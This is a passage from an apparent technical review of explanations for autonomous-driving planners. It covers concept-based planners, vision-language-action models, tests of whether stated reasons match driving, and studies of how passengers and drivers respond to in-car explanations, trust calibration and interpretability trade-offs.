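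The preprint also reports a study with 120 people. For the published version, The Rundown describes two online studies, one of them with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other compared the concept display with one that showed speed and steering, using the answers of 99 people who had passed attention checks. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including in surprising situations.

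The comparison with speed and steering is sensible because any additional information might make people watch more closely. But a person was driving the car in the clips from public roads, so participants were not dealing with a planner in control. They also faced none of the pressure of a moving car. The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner and a limited number of situations, and say that drivers needed time to understand the probabilities. None of the studies measured whether the display prevents crashes.

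### What "causally faithful" covers

Motional and MIT describe CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful, meaning that the concepts determine what the planner does. There is good reason to accept this for the main version of CW-Net, because its new reward layer uses the concept values to score the paths, so nothing in the scene can affect the score without changing at least one of those values. Attention weights and features found afterwards don't provide this guarantee.

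However, the guarantee applies to the units, not to the labels people read, because a unit's exact value can carry information unrelated to its label. Suppose a cyclist is near, and the "close to cyclist" unit has a value of 0.80 when the lead car is standing still and 0.90 when it is moving off. Both values would look like a nearby cyclist on the display, but the reward layer receives the exact values and could learn to brake only at 0.90. Braking would then depend on the lead car's movement, even though the unit is labelled "close to cyclist".

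The preprint's figures offer indirect evidence that CW-Net's units may pass on more information than their labels describe. If they passed on only what the labels describe, a planner relying on labels with 23 per cent precision should drive noticeably worse than the original, but it drove almost exactly as well. Training also rewarded CW-Net for copying the original planner, and so favoured passing on any information that helped with that, whether or not it matched the label. A direct test would replace each unit's value with the correct human label, 0 or 1, and run the planner again. If it then drove much worse, the units had been carrying information beyond their labels.

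The guarantee also covers only one stage of the system. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, but in the cyclist test the backup system triggered it, and no one could have learned that from the concept values. Similarly, the researchers left out a fourth track case because the stage that generates the candidate paths had caused the stop before the concepts came into play. If every candidate path ends in a stop, the car will stop whatever the concept values are.

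The explanation "approaching stopped vehicle" was thus faithful, because the planner did respond to that unit, but it was also false, because no stopped vehicle was there. This mismatch is useful to an engineer because it exposes a fault, but a passenger who reads the same words on a screen will probably look for the vehicle.

### Choosing between found features and built-in concepts

A company that already has a planner on the road can train a sparse autoencoder on recorded drives without changing how its cars behave. CW-Net replaces the planner's last step, so the company would have to validate the car's driving again, even if the scores differ by only 1 per cent. It would also have to do this if it switched off features in the car, as in *Driving the Wrong Way*.

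The choice between built-in concepts and found features also depends on what kind of fault the engineer is looking for. Found features can reveal surprises, such as a model using a car ahead as a sign of a traffic light. Nobody would have put that on a list of concepts, so a concept layer trained on such a list would not have displayed it. However, naming found features takes a great deal of work and often fails. Built-in concepts suit recurring questions, such as whether the planner takes account of cyclists. They are also the only practical option for a live display, since a safety driver can't interpret feature 177.

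Such a display has to be short. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) found that people could use at most 32 concepts, whereas the autoencoder in GTRS had 256 features. The study also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the categories they are supposed to explain, and it recommends using only concepts that the network learns easily. By that standard, "close to cyclist" should have stayed off the display until the planner received cyclists as an input. But this would have hidden the low value that alerted the driver. It might be better to show the unit's accuracy next to its name, at least to engineers.

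An engineer can run some quick checks before relying on either kind of explanation. Turning a useful feature up or down should change the driving more than doing the same to a randomly chosen feature. The feature's name should also describe it accurately in scenes that nobody used to choose the name.

The car's log also needs to record which part of the system issued each braking command. In the cyclist test, one line showing that the backup system had overridden the planner would have explained the stop immediately.

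## Judging explanations written in words

Passengers need no training to understand a written explanation such as "slowing for the cyclist who is about to cross our lane". Written explanations can also describe almost any situation, whereas a concept display can show only those on its designers' list. But a language model can produce a convincing reason for nearly any manoeuvre, so a reviewer has to find out where in the system the explanation comes from and whether the car's path depends on it.

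### From captions to reasoning

In 2018 Jinkyu Kim and other researchers released BDD-X, a dataset in which people watched recordings of human driving and wrote down what the driver did and why. These people had not driven the car, so they were guessing at the driver's reasons, and a network trained on their explanations learns to make similar guesses. For LINGO-1 (2023), the British company Wayve used commentary from the drivers themselves. LINGO-1 described driving but did not control a car. Its successor, LINGO-2 (2024), generated both the commentary and the driving.

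Systems of this second kind are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output both text and a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that generates its reason before its path:

1. The model turns images from several cameras and the car's recent movement into tokens.
2. It generates a short text that names a decision and its causes, such as slowing for a cyclist.
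3. A second network, the path generator, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a path for the next six seconds or so.

The path generator has direct access to the scene, so it can bypass the written reason even though the reason comes first. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the generator attends to the stored keys and values for the whole sequence, which includes the images, the car's movement and the text. At the invented junction, the generator could brake because of the lead car while the text gives the cyclist as the reason. CW-Net's main version has no such bypass.

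Nvidia added a phase of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its text and path agree, and reports that this improved the consistency between them by 37 per cent. The text and path can agree because one causes the other, or because both respond to the same images.

### Describing the scene without the cause

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections of driving explanations for including vague advice to be cautious and irrelevant remarks about sunny weather or wide roads. Such text can be accurate without explaining anything the car did.

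*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish objects that affect the ego vehicle's behaviour from those that are merely present. An object is "active" if removing it would change what the ego vehicle does, and "dormant" if it would start to matter after one quick change, such as a waiting pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A "distractor" is visible but irrelevant. At the junction, the cyclist should be classed as active and the parked car as a distractor.

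One study tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on 7,285 questions about real scenes. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better were no better at predicting how the path should change in an altered scene. With so few models, the study could have detected only a strong relationship, so this is modest evidence that the two abilities are separate. The reference answers also depend on judgement, because a language model drafted the causal description of each scene and human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of these descriptions.

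### Reasons that fit a known outcome

Human-written explanations are expensive, so developers often have a large "teacher" model write the explanations used to train a driving model. Many also show the teacher the path the recorded car later took. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing this path affects the teacher's explanations.

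They chose 100 scenes in which the car braked hard, stopped or turned sharply, and had the same teacher explain each scene twice. The images, instructions and settings were the same both times, but in one version the teacher also received ten points along the path the car actually drove. Two people then rated all 200 explanations without knowing which version each came from. They gave each explanation 0 to 2 points on each of four criteria: support in the scene, absence of invented facts, specificity and logical coherence. The sum was the explanation's causal faithfulness score.

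Explanations scored lower on all four qualities when the teacher could see the path while writing them. The rate of severe hallucinations, meaning invented facts that mattered to the decision, rose from 29 to 50 per cent. In one case the teacher invented a mandatory-turn sign. Raters also compared the two explanations of each scene side by side. In 200 judgements, they preferred the one written without the path 121 times and the one written with it 48 times, with 31 ties.

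Because the two versions differed only in the path, the study is good evidence that seeing the outcome makes the reasons worse. The hallucination rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, since the scenes were chosen to be difficult. "Causal faithfulness" here means only that the reasons fit the visible scene. The raters could not check what had produced the teacher's decision, so even a full score would not show that an explanation gives the actual cause.

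Nvidia's labelling procedure partly guards against this problem. Human labellers first list possible causes from the two seconds before a decision. They then watch the next six seconds and write the reason using only causes already on their list, though by then they know the outcome.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose withholding the path until the model has committed to a decision. The model first receives only the scene, gives its reasons and states a decision, such as slowing down and going straight on. It then receives six candidate paths and must pick the one that matches its decision. During training, it gets a reward only if it picks the candidate closest to the path actually driven, and the size of the reward depends on how many items on a checklist about the scene its reasons satisfy.

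With one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, withholding the paths raised the share of correct picks from 28.1 to 56.6 per cent before any training; guessing would give about 17 per cent. Training on correct picks alone raised the share to 76.4 per cent but the faithfulness score only from 0.431 to 0.442, on a scale of 0 to 1, so a model can learn to choose the right path without giving better reasons for it. With the checklist, the faithfulness score reached 0.658.

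The checklist mattered much less for a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose score rose from 0.738 to 0.805 without it and to 0.822 with it. Another language model assigned these scores, and the checklist rewards similar qualities, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write explanations that such a grader scores highly.

### Scoring the decision and the reason together

Some models select reasons from a fixed list, and these reasons are easier to score than free text. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 22,835 dashcam images with human labels. For each image, the model predicts one or more of four actions, such as stopping, and one or more of 21 reasons, such as "obstacle: rider".

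Their joint score counts a prediction as correct only if the action and the reason both match the labels. The network scored 48.73 per cent, against 46.2 for an earlier model. Hosseini Azad and colleagues take this to mean that it made the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73 per cent of cases, but an F1 score is not a share of cases. For each image it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

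where $TP$ is the number of correct action-reason pairs the network predicted, $FP$ the number of wrong pairs it predicted, and $FN$ the number of correct pairs it missed. The joint score is the average over all images.

Suppose two networks each label ten images, and every image has two correct pairs. Network A always predicts one correct pair and one wrong one, so each image scores 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Network B gets both pairs right in five images and both wrong in the other five.

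| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint F1 | 50% | 50% |
| Images with every pair right | 0% | 50% |
| Images with at least one pair right | 100% | 50% |

A joint F1 of 48.73 per cent can therefore result from very different shares of fully correct images. One would have to count those images directly to learn how often the network is right for the right reason.

The list of valid pairs is another problem because it includes "stop" with "no lane on the left", so a network can get credit for naming a feature of the road that did not make anyone stop. Rare reasons also have little effect on the average. "Obstacle: rider", the label that would fit the cyclist at the junction, applies to only 233 images, and the network's F1 score for it was 0.114. When Hosseini Azad and colleagues gave all 33 valid pairs equal weight, the joint score fell to 36.87 per cent.

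The network also chooses its action first, then uses that action as an input when selecting reasons. This helps it choose suitable ones. In a version trained only to give reasons, supplying the correct actions instead of predicted ones raised the F1 score for reasons from 0.542 to 0.607. But the reasons can't have influenced the action, so the joint score measures agreement with human labels, not what caused the decision.

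### Editing the reasoning

When a model generates its text before its path, a reviewer can replace the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the path changes. An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), instead compared models trained with and without reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's own movement and route caused large drops. This suggests the reasoning was a by-product, but the comparison can't show whether a particular trained model uses its text.

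In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning text of four trained models. They deleted the text, inserted the decision from another scene, or changed the decision itself, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any change of wording can shift the output a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres.

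| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

The ORION figures come from a different dataset, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. ORION and AutoVLA reacted more when the text was missing than when its meaning changed. Alpamayo-1.5 had extra reinforcement learning that the tested version of R1 lacked. It responded consistently to meaning, but its largest shift was only about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras.

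Deleting the text from Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path hardly more than rewording it did. The path generator can evidently work from the images alone, although a false sentence can send it off course. Editing the text therefore shows that text *can* influence a path, but not that the original text determined the original path.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests at Uber in the CARLA simulator. A text that made ORION plan to slow down shortened the distance it planned to travel over three seconds by 0.437 metres. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affected ORION's path regardless of what it meant.

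The meaning of the text affected how Alpamayo-1.5 drove. On an empty road, text about a car ahead left the ego vehicle 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues also placed real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The ego vehicle always stopped without this text, but with it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car every time. Alpamayo had trained on real roads, so CARLA's simulated images were unfamiliar to it. This probably made it rely more on the text, so the researchers treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

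### Comparing the text with the path

Checking whether the text matches the path the car drives is much easier, but the result can be misleading. In the Uber tests, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its action in at least 74 per cent of cases at every distance from the obstacle, even though the meaning of the text had no effect on the action. Alpamayo-1.5's match rate fell to 13 per cent in one situation, partly because its text kept calling for braking after the car had nearly stopped.

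Manalu and colleagues compared the direction given in each model's text with the direction of its path. When AutoVLA's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance.

The second figure may exaggerate the problem. Nvidia's labels include "nudges", in which the car shifts sideways around an obstacle and then returns, and the comparison used only the end of the path. A car that nudges left on a road bending right would end up on the right and count as a contradiction. Measuring the sideways shift from the lane centre as the car passes the obstacle would be fairer.

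### Changing the scene

Researchers can extend a removal test to text by deleting an object and checking whether the stated reason and the path both change. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the object each model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. The new text consistently left out the erased object, an encouraging result because it shows that the models do not simply repeat stock reasons.

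The planned path did not always change when the written explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. When the researchers erased the truck, the model's explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed much the same. The researchers present such mismatches as examples, so their frequency is unclear.

The reviewer should also erase objects that the text does not mention. Suppose the network at the invented junction slows because of the lead car, but its text names the cyclist. Erasing the cyclist would change the text but not the path. If the reviewer erased the lead car instead, the path would change, and the text might still name the cyclist. Together, these results would show that the network slowed because of the lead car.

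### Predicting what the model will do next

A useful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in a similar situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 language models. Their study did not concern driving: the models answered yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other language models acted as observers and predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is

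$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

The gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model itself. This is the best evidence that they can be informative, but 5 to 15 per cent of them led every observer to the wrong prediction.

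For a driving model, the observer could see the junction, the planned path and the text, then predict whether the car would slow at the same junction without the cyclist. If the network relies on the lead car, the text "slowing for the cyclist" would lead the observer to predict, wrongly, that the car would not slow. But most observers would make the same prediction without the text, so the text would produce no gain in accuracy and would seem useless rather than misleading. A reviewer should therefore include scenes in which the obvious guess is wrong, and count the explanations that mislead every observer separately from the average gain.

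Closely matched cases are harder to find in driving than in medical records. Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed in at most two recorded features, but two recordings of the same junction differ in far more ways. A simulator can produce closer pairs, but a model trained on real roads may behave differently in simulation, as Alpamayo probably did in CARLA.

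## Giving explanations to the people in the car

People in a moving car usually get one chance to understand an explanation, while an engineer can replay the scene as often as necessary to check it. Only some of the people in the car can act on the explanation.

In Level 2 automation, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and must step in whenever the car makes a mistake. The car often gives no warning, because a system that has missed a cyclist has nothing to trigger an alarm. The most useful information for this driver is what the car has and hasn't detected. If a display at the invented junction showed the lead car and the parked car but not the cyclist, a driver who could see her through the windscreen would know to brake.

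In a Level 3 car, the person may read or watch a film until the car asks them to take over. An explanation can direct their eyes to the hazard, but it also takes time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2.72 seconds the ego vehicle would travel almost 22 metres, but the cyclist's path crosses its lane 18 metres ahead. A request at that distance would come too late for most people, even with a good explanation.

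An explanation can affect how anxious robotaxi passengers feel, whether they can stop watching the road, and whether they ride again. It can't help them avoid a crash, because they have no controls. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue that passengers can still trust a driverless car too much, because they may rely on it in conditions where it doesn't work. This is probably a bigger risk for owners than for robotaxi passengers, since a robotaxi company decides where and when its cars drive.

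### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what a car should tell its driver. In a simulator at Stanford University, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course. They drove themselves, but the car braked automatically when something suddenly blocked the road. One group heard no message. The others heard a voice announce the action ("Car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

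Drivers who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing.

This experiment measured behaviour, which few studies of driving explanations do, but its evidence on safety is weak. The messages had a significant effect on only one of six measures of driving, and no significant effect on the other five, which included collisions and missed stop signs. With six independent measures, the chance that at least one will pass the usual test of significance by luck is about one in four.

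Drivers accepted the system more readily when it gave a reason. The researchers also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. They state that a higher score means more positive feelings, yet drivers who heard the combined message scored 15.57, while the group they describe as most positive scored 11.75.

### What passengers want to know, and when

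*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) studied passengers in cars on real roads, using mixed-reality displays. One display showed what the car had detected, another showed where its model's attention was focused, and a third combined the two. The display stayed on all the time for some passengers and appeared only in risky traffic for others.

Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their ratings of trust, safety and their own awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons. Limiting explanations to risky traffic was most useful when passengers had too much information to take in. In *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) likewise found that displays of detected objects worked better than attention heatmaps. Because attention often fails removal tests, there is little reason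 to show passengers heatmaps.

Kim and Kim conclude that passengers need to know what the car is doing rather than why. This seems to contradict Koo and colleagues, but the two studies use "what" and "why" differently. In Koo's simulator study, "Obstacle ahead" counted as a "why" message, while in Kim and Kim's terms a box drawn around the obstacle would count as showing what the car perceives. In both studies, people responded well to learning what the car had detected. Koo's participants were also driving rather than riding as passengers.

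*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) concludes that people mainly want explanations in near-crashes and other risky situations, and prefer to hear them before the car acts. It draws on several experiments, including *To Explain or Not to Explain*, in which Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving clips.

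Meeting both preferences is hard. *TimelyTale* recorded when passengers on real roads wanted an explanation, and found that the car's movements and the passengers' bodily signals were among the best predictors. But a passenger's body reacts to a hard stop only after the stop has begun, so a system that waits for this reaction will explain too late. It would also need to use the planned path to predict which manoeuvres will surprise people.

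*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a car should sometimes say nothing. In the study, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car and watched the road, used a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video without breaks. In one set of rides, a voice explained every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

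Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, but their trust in it was no different. The researchers decided in advance when the voice would speak and controlled what each passenger was doing. A real car would have to detect whether its passenger was busy, and could get this wrong.

### When explanations contain mistakes

A specific explanation can reveal that the car has misidentified something. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, examined how this affects passengers. In the study, 39 people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride the explanations were vague, with "road user" for a pedestrian and "vehicle" for a cyclist. The other two rides had specific explanations, with 5 per cent of them wrong on one ride and 50 per cent on the other. The car drove safely on every ride.

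The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the last column. That column, from the 2024 preprint of *A Transparency Paradox?*, gives the average number of times passengers pressed a button because they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Explanations | Visibly wrong | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
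| Specific, few mistakes | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, many mistakes | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt about equally safe and calm with vague explanations and with specific ones that were nearly always right. Frequent mistakes made them more anxious. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions.

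A company could therefore keep passengers calmer by making its explanations vague enough to hide mistakes. The calm was justified in this experiment because the mistakes were designed not to affect the driving. On a real road, mistakes might affect it, as Uber's changing labels did in Tempe. An explanation as vague as "road user ahead" would have hidden those changes from the safety driver.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations more directly. In an online study, 232 people watched short simulated drives, each in three versions with identical driving. The first version explained the drive correctly, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, and the third got both the action and the reason wrong.

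| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | Would rely on it rather than drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 5.16 | 6.38 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.68 | 3.13 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 2.84 | 2.20 | 16% |

Participants lost confidence in the driving itself, although the car drove the same way in every version. Their reaction may be sensible, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the pedestrian's path badly, so a wrong explanation is some evidence of a fault even when the car brakes correctly.

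The effect could be smaller in ordinary use. Participants watched each drive three times with conflicting explanations, which made the mistakes easier to spot. A passenger looking at a phone might not notice them. The study collected only ratings and stated preferences, so it doesn't show how often people would really take control.

### Trust and calibrated trust

Many studies treat higher trust as a success, but *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared earlier experiments and found that explanations don't always raise trust. A better goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) explains that people who trust a system too much may misuse it, while those who trust it too little may not use it at all.

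One can measure calibration by asking people, before each situation, how likely the car is to handle it without help, and comparing their answers with how often it does:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert t_i - r_i \rvert$$

Here $t_i$ is people's average estimate for situation $i$, $r_i$ is the car's actual success rate, and $n$ is the number of situations. Lower values are better. The percentages in this table are invented.

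| Situation | Car's success rate | Trust, no explanation | Trust, confident explanation | Trust, explanation with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 99 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Heavy rain | 80 | 70 | 92 | 75 |
| Roadworks at night | 50 | 55 | 90 | 45 |
| **Average** | **76.3** | **70** | **92.3** | **70** |
| **Calibration error** | | **9.7** | **18.7** | **6.3** |

The confident explanation raises average trust from 70 to 92.3 but nearly doubles the calibration error. Most of that increase comes from the roadworks, where people now expect the car to succeed nine times out of ten but it fails half the time. The explanation that includes the system's uncertainty leaves average trust unchanged and improves calibration. On an ordinary trust questionnaire, the confident explanation would score higher and the other would show no benefit.

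People can also calibrate their trust through experience. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* describes an experiment in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the car had clearly shown its limits. But experience doesn't always prevent misuse. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some knowingly bypassed the check for hands on the wheel, and others used the system in unsafe places because they didn't understand its limits.

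### How an explanation can make driving less safe

Distraction is the most obvious danger for a supervising driver, who may look at a display or think about a message instead of watching the road. Hamid and colleagues cite earlier research in which in-car voice systems measurably distracted people. In their own experiment, they measured interruption only by asking passengers how disruptive the voice was.

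In an emergency, a driver may also have too much to process. *Explainability in Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which people most trusted explanations of what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour, but these explanations increased their mental workload. More workload doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. In the Stanford simulator, drivers who heard the longest message stayed on the road better than those who heard only "Car is braking". But the car was braking for them, so this result is weak evidence about drivers who must respond to an emergency themselves.

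A late explanation can be worse than none if it delays a takeover. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the simulated car asked drivers to take over seven seconds before a collision. At 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to say, while "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second. Drivers can start reacting while they listen, but the longer message has five words before "obstacle", which tells them what to look for. The evidence that people prefer explanations before the car acts comes from ratings, not takeover times.

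Explanations that sound confident may also make people trust a faulty system. Kaufman and colleagues mention an earlier study, not about driving, in which non-experts tended not to notice when explanations were wrong and believed the system anyway. The Tesla interviews show that people misuse driver assistance, but not that explanations caused the misuse.

To find out whether explanations cause overtrust, researchers have to let the car fail without warning and see who intervenes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator test that could serve as a model. The car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent it. The researchers had told participants that the system might make mistakes in detecting objects and that they would need to intervene, which probably made them more alert than ordinary owners.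 Repeating this test with and without explanations would measure overtrust by what drivers do.

People may also distrust a car that is driving well and take over when they shouldn't. The evidence for this is again mostly opinion, because Omeiza and colleagues did not let passengers take control and Kaufman and colleagues showed people videos. In interviews also discussed in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, which covered 26 safety drivers, drivers did describe taking over early, but they were dealing with defective software and may have been right to intervene.

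### Choosing and testing an explanation

A team can use the following procedure for a supervising driver or someone who may have to take over. For passengers, the team can skip the takeover tests and instead ask what the car reacted to and measure how much the explanation interrupted them.

1. **Decide what the person should do differently.** If they have time only to brake, use an alarm. If they can do nothing and the event is minor, say nothing.
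2. **Choose the content.** Show a supervising driver what the car has detected and where it plans to go, so that a missing cyclist stands out. Give someone taking over the hazard and its direction, such as "Cyclist, right". Use "because" only if tests on the model support the stated cause.
3. **Work out the time available.** Subtract the takeover time from the time left before the hazard, and use the time that slow drivers need, not the average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.
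4. **Choose the moment.** *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what they have missed. This is a promising idea, but its authors have yet to test it with users. Looking at a cyclist also doesn't guarantee that the driver has noticed her, so urgent warnings should not depend on it.
5. **Match the detail to what the system can reliably identify.** If it often confuses cyclists with pedestrians, "person crossing" is better than a guess. Tell a supervising driver when the system is uncertain, and keep the original labels in the log for engineers.
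6. **Compare the explanation with a plain tone and with nothing.** Assign people to the three versions at random and use the same drives for all of them. Include drives in which the car handles everything, asks for help, or fails silently, and some in which it drives well but gives a wrong explanation.
7. **Measure the quality of the takeover as well as its speed.** Record the whole range of takeover times, the smallest gap to the hazard, and how sharply people brake and steer. Someone who grabs the wheel quickly may still swerve into the next lane.
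8. **Count correct and unnecessary interventions.** Suppose that, without an explanation, drivers step in during 30 of 50 silent failures and 5 of 50 sound drives. With one, they step in during 40 failures and 25 sound drives. They catch more failures, but they also interrupt half the sound drives, so the explanation may only have made them nervous.
9. **Measure calibration, then satisfaction.** Before the study starts, decide how much worse takeovers, error detection and calibration may get before the team rejects the explanation. Use satisfaction only to choose between versions that pass, because people may prefer a version that makes them slower to brake.

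## Weighing transparency against safety

An explanation can distract a driver or make people trust a car too much, but a better display can prevent some of that harm. Transparency may also cause problems that no display can fix. A model that is easier to interpret might predict less accurately, an explanation might take too long to compute, and published details might help a competitor or an attacker.

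### Does a readable model predict less accurately?

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, tested whether explainability reduces performance in ChauffeurNet, a planner that takes a top-down image of the scene and predicts the next ten points on the ego vehicle's path. They first added an ordinary attention layer, which weights each area of the image, and the predicted paths became less accurate. The attention maps were also of little use because they highlighted almost everything that might matter.

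Kim and Bansal show the errors as bars on a chart without exact figures, but the chart's scales limit how large the loss of accuracy can have been. They run from 1.0 to 2.2 pixels for the average error and from 2.2 to 4.6 pixels for the error at the last point. The picture covers 80 metres with 400 pixels, so one pixel is 20 centimetres. The attention layer can therefore have added at most 24 centimetres to the average error and 48 centimetres to the final one.

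Their remedy processes the scene in two branches. One applies attention and then compresses the result into a single short list of numbers (the bottleneck), which pushes the network to attend only to what matters most. The other gives the planner the road layout directly, because passing the layout through the bottleneck either spread the attention widely or made the paths worse. With both branches, the paths were slightly more accurate than the original planner's, and the attention maps were much sparser.

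When Kim and Bansal added position information to the bottleneck, the maps became even sparser and lined up better with the objects that seemed to matter, but the path error rose slightly. It was still lower than the original planner's.

The remedy also leaves part of the computation unexplained, because the attention map can't show how the planner used the road layout it received directly. In some scenes, the attention map left out the oncoming lanes at a junction, and Kim and Bansal could not tell whether the planner had used those lanes.

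In *Recall to Predict*, Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) claim that a motion predictor can be readable and still match the state of the art. Their model picks six starting paths from a library of 4,096 taken from recorded driving, and a second stage adjusts them to the scene. An engineer can see which six paths the model started from.

The table compares the model with the best opaque single model on each measure. The researchers tested two sizes of the model on Waymo's data, and the table shows the better one. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1, and a high value requires sensible confidence scores as well as accurate paths.

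| Measure | *Recall to Predict* | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, minADE (metres) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Argoverse 2, average error of the top-ranked path (metres) | 1.75 | 1.41 |
| Argoverse 2, miss rate | 17% | 13% |
| Waymo, minADE (metres) | 0.547 | 0.538 |
| Waymo, mean average precision | 0.337 | 0.435 |

These results don't support the claim. On Waymo's minADE, the readable model comes close and beats several well-known predictors, including MTR. But its mean average precision is 23 per cent below the best single model's. Vivekanandan and colleagues attribute this gap to the part of the network that assigns confidence scores, which they had not calibrated. They also report that the model represents pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely, because most of the paths in its library come from vehicles.

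Readability may not have caused the gap. The model used a quarter as much map information as one of its rivals, and the researchers lacked the resources to train it at the size they thought appropriate. A fairer test compares a planner with a modified version of itself, as Kim and Bansal did. In a similar test of CW-Net, the planner with a concept layer, most driving scores were within 1 per cent of the original planner's. The evidence that readability unavoidably reduces accuracy is therefore weak, although both modified planners kept large parts that nobody can read.

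### How long an explanation takes

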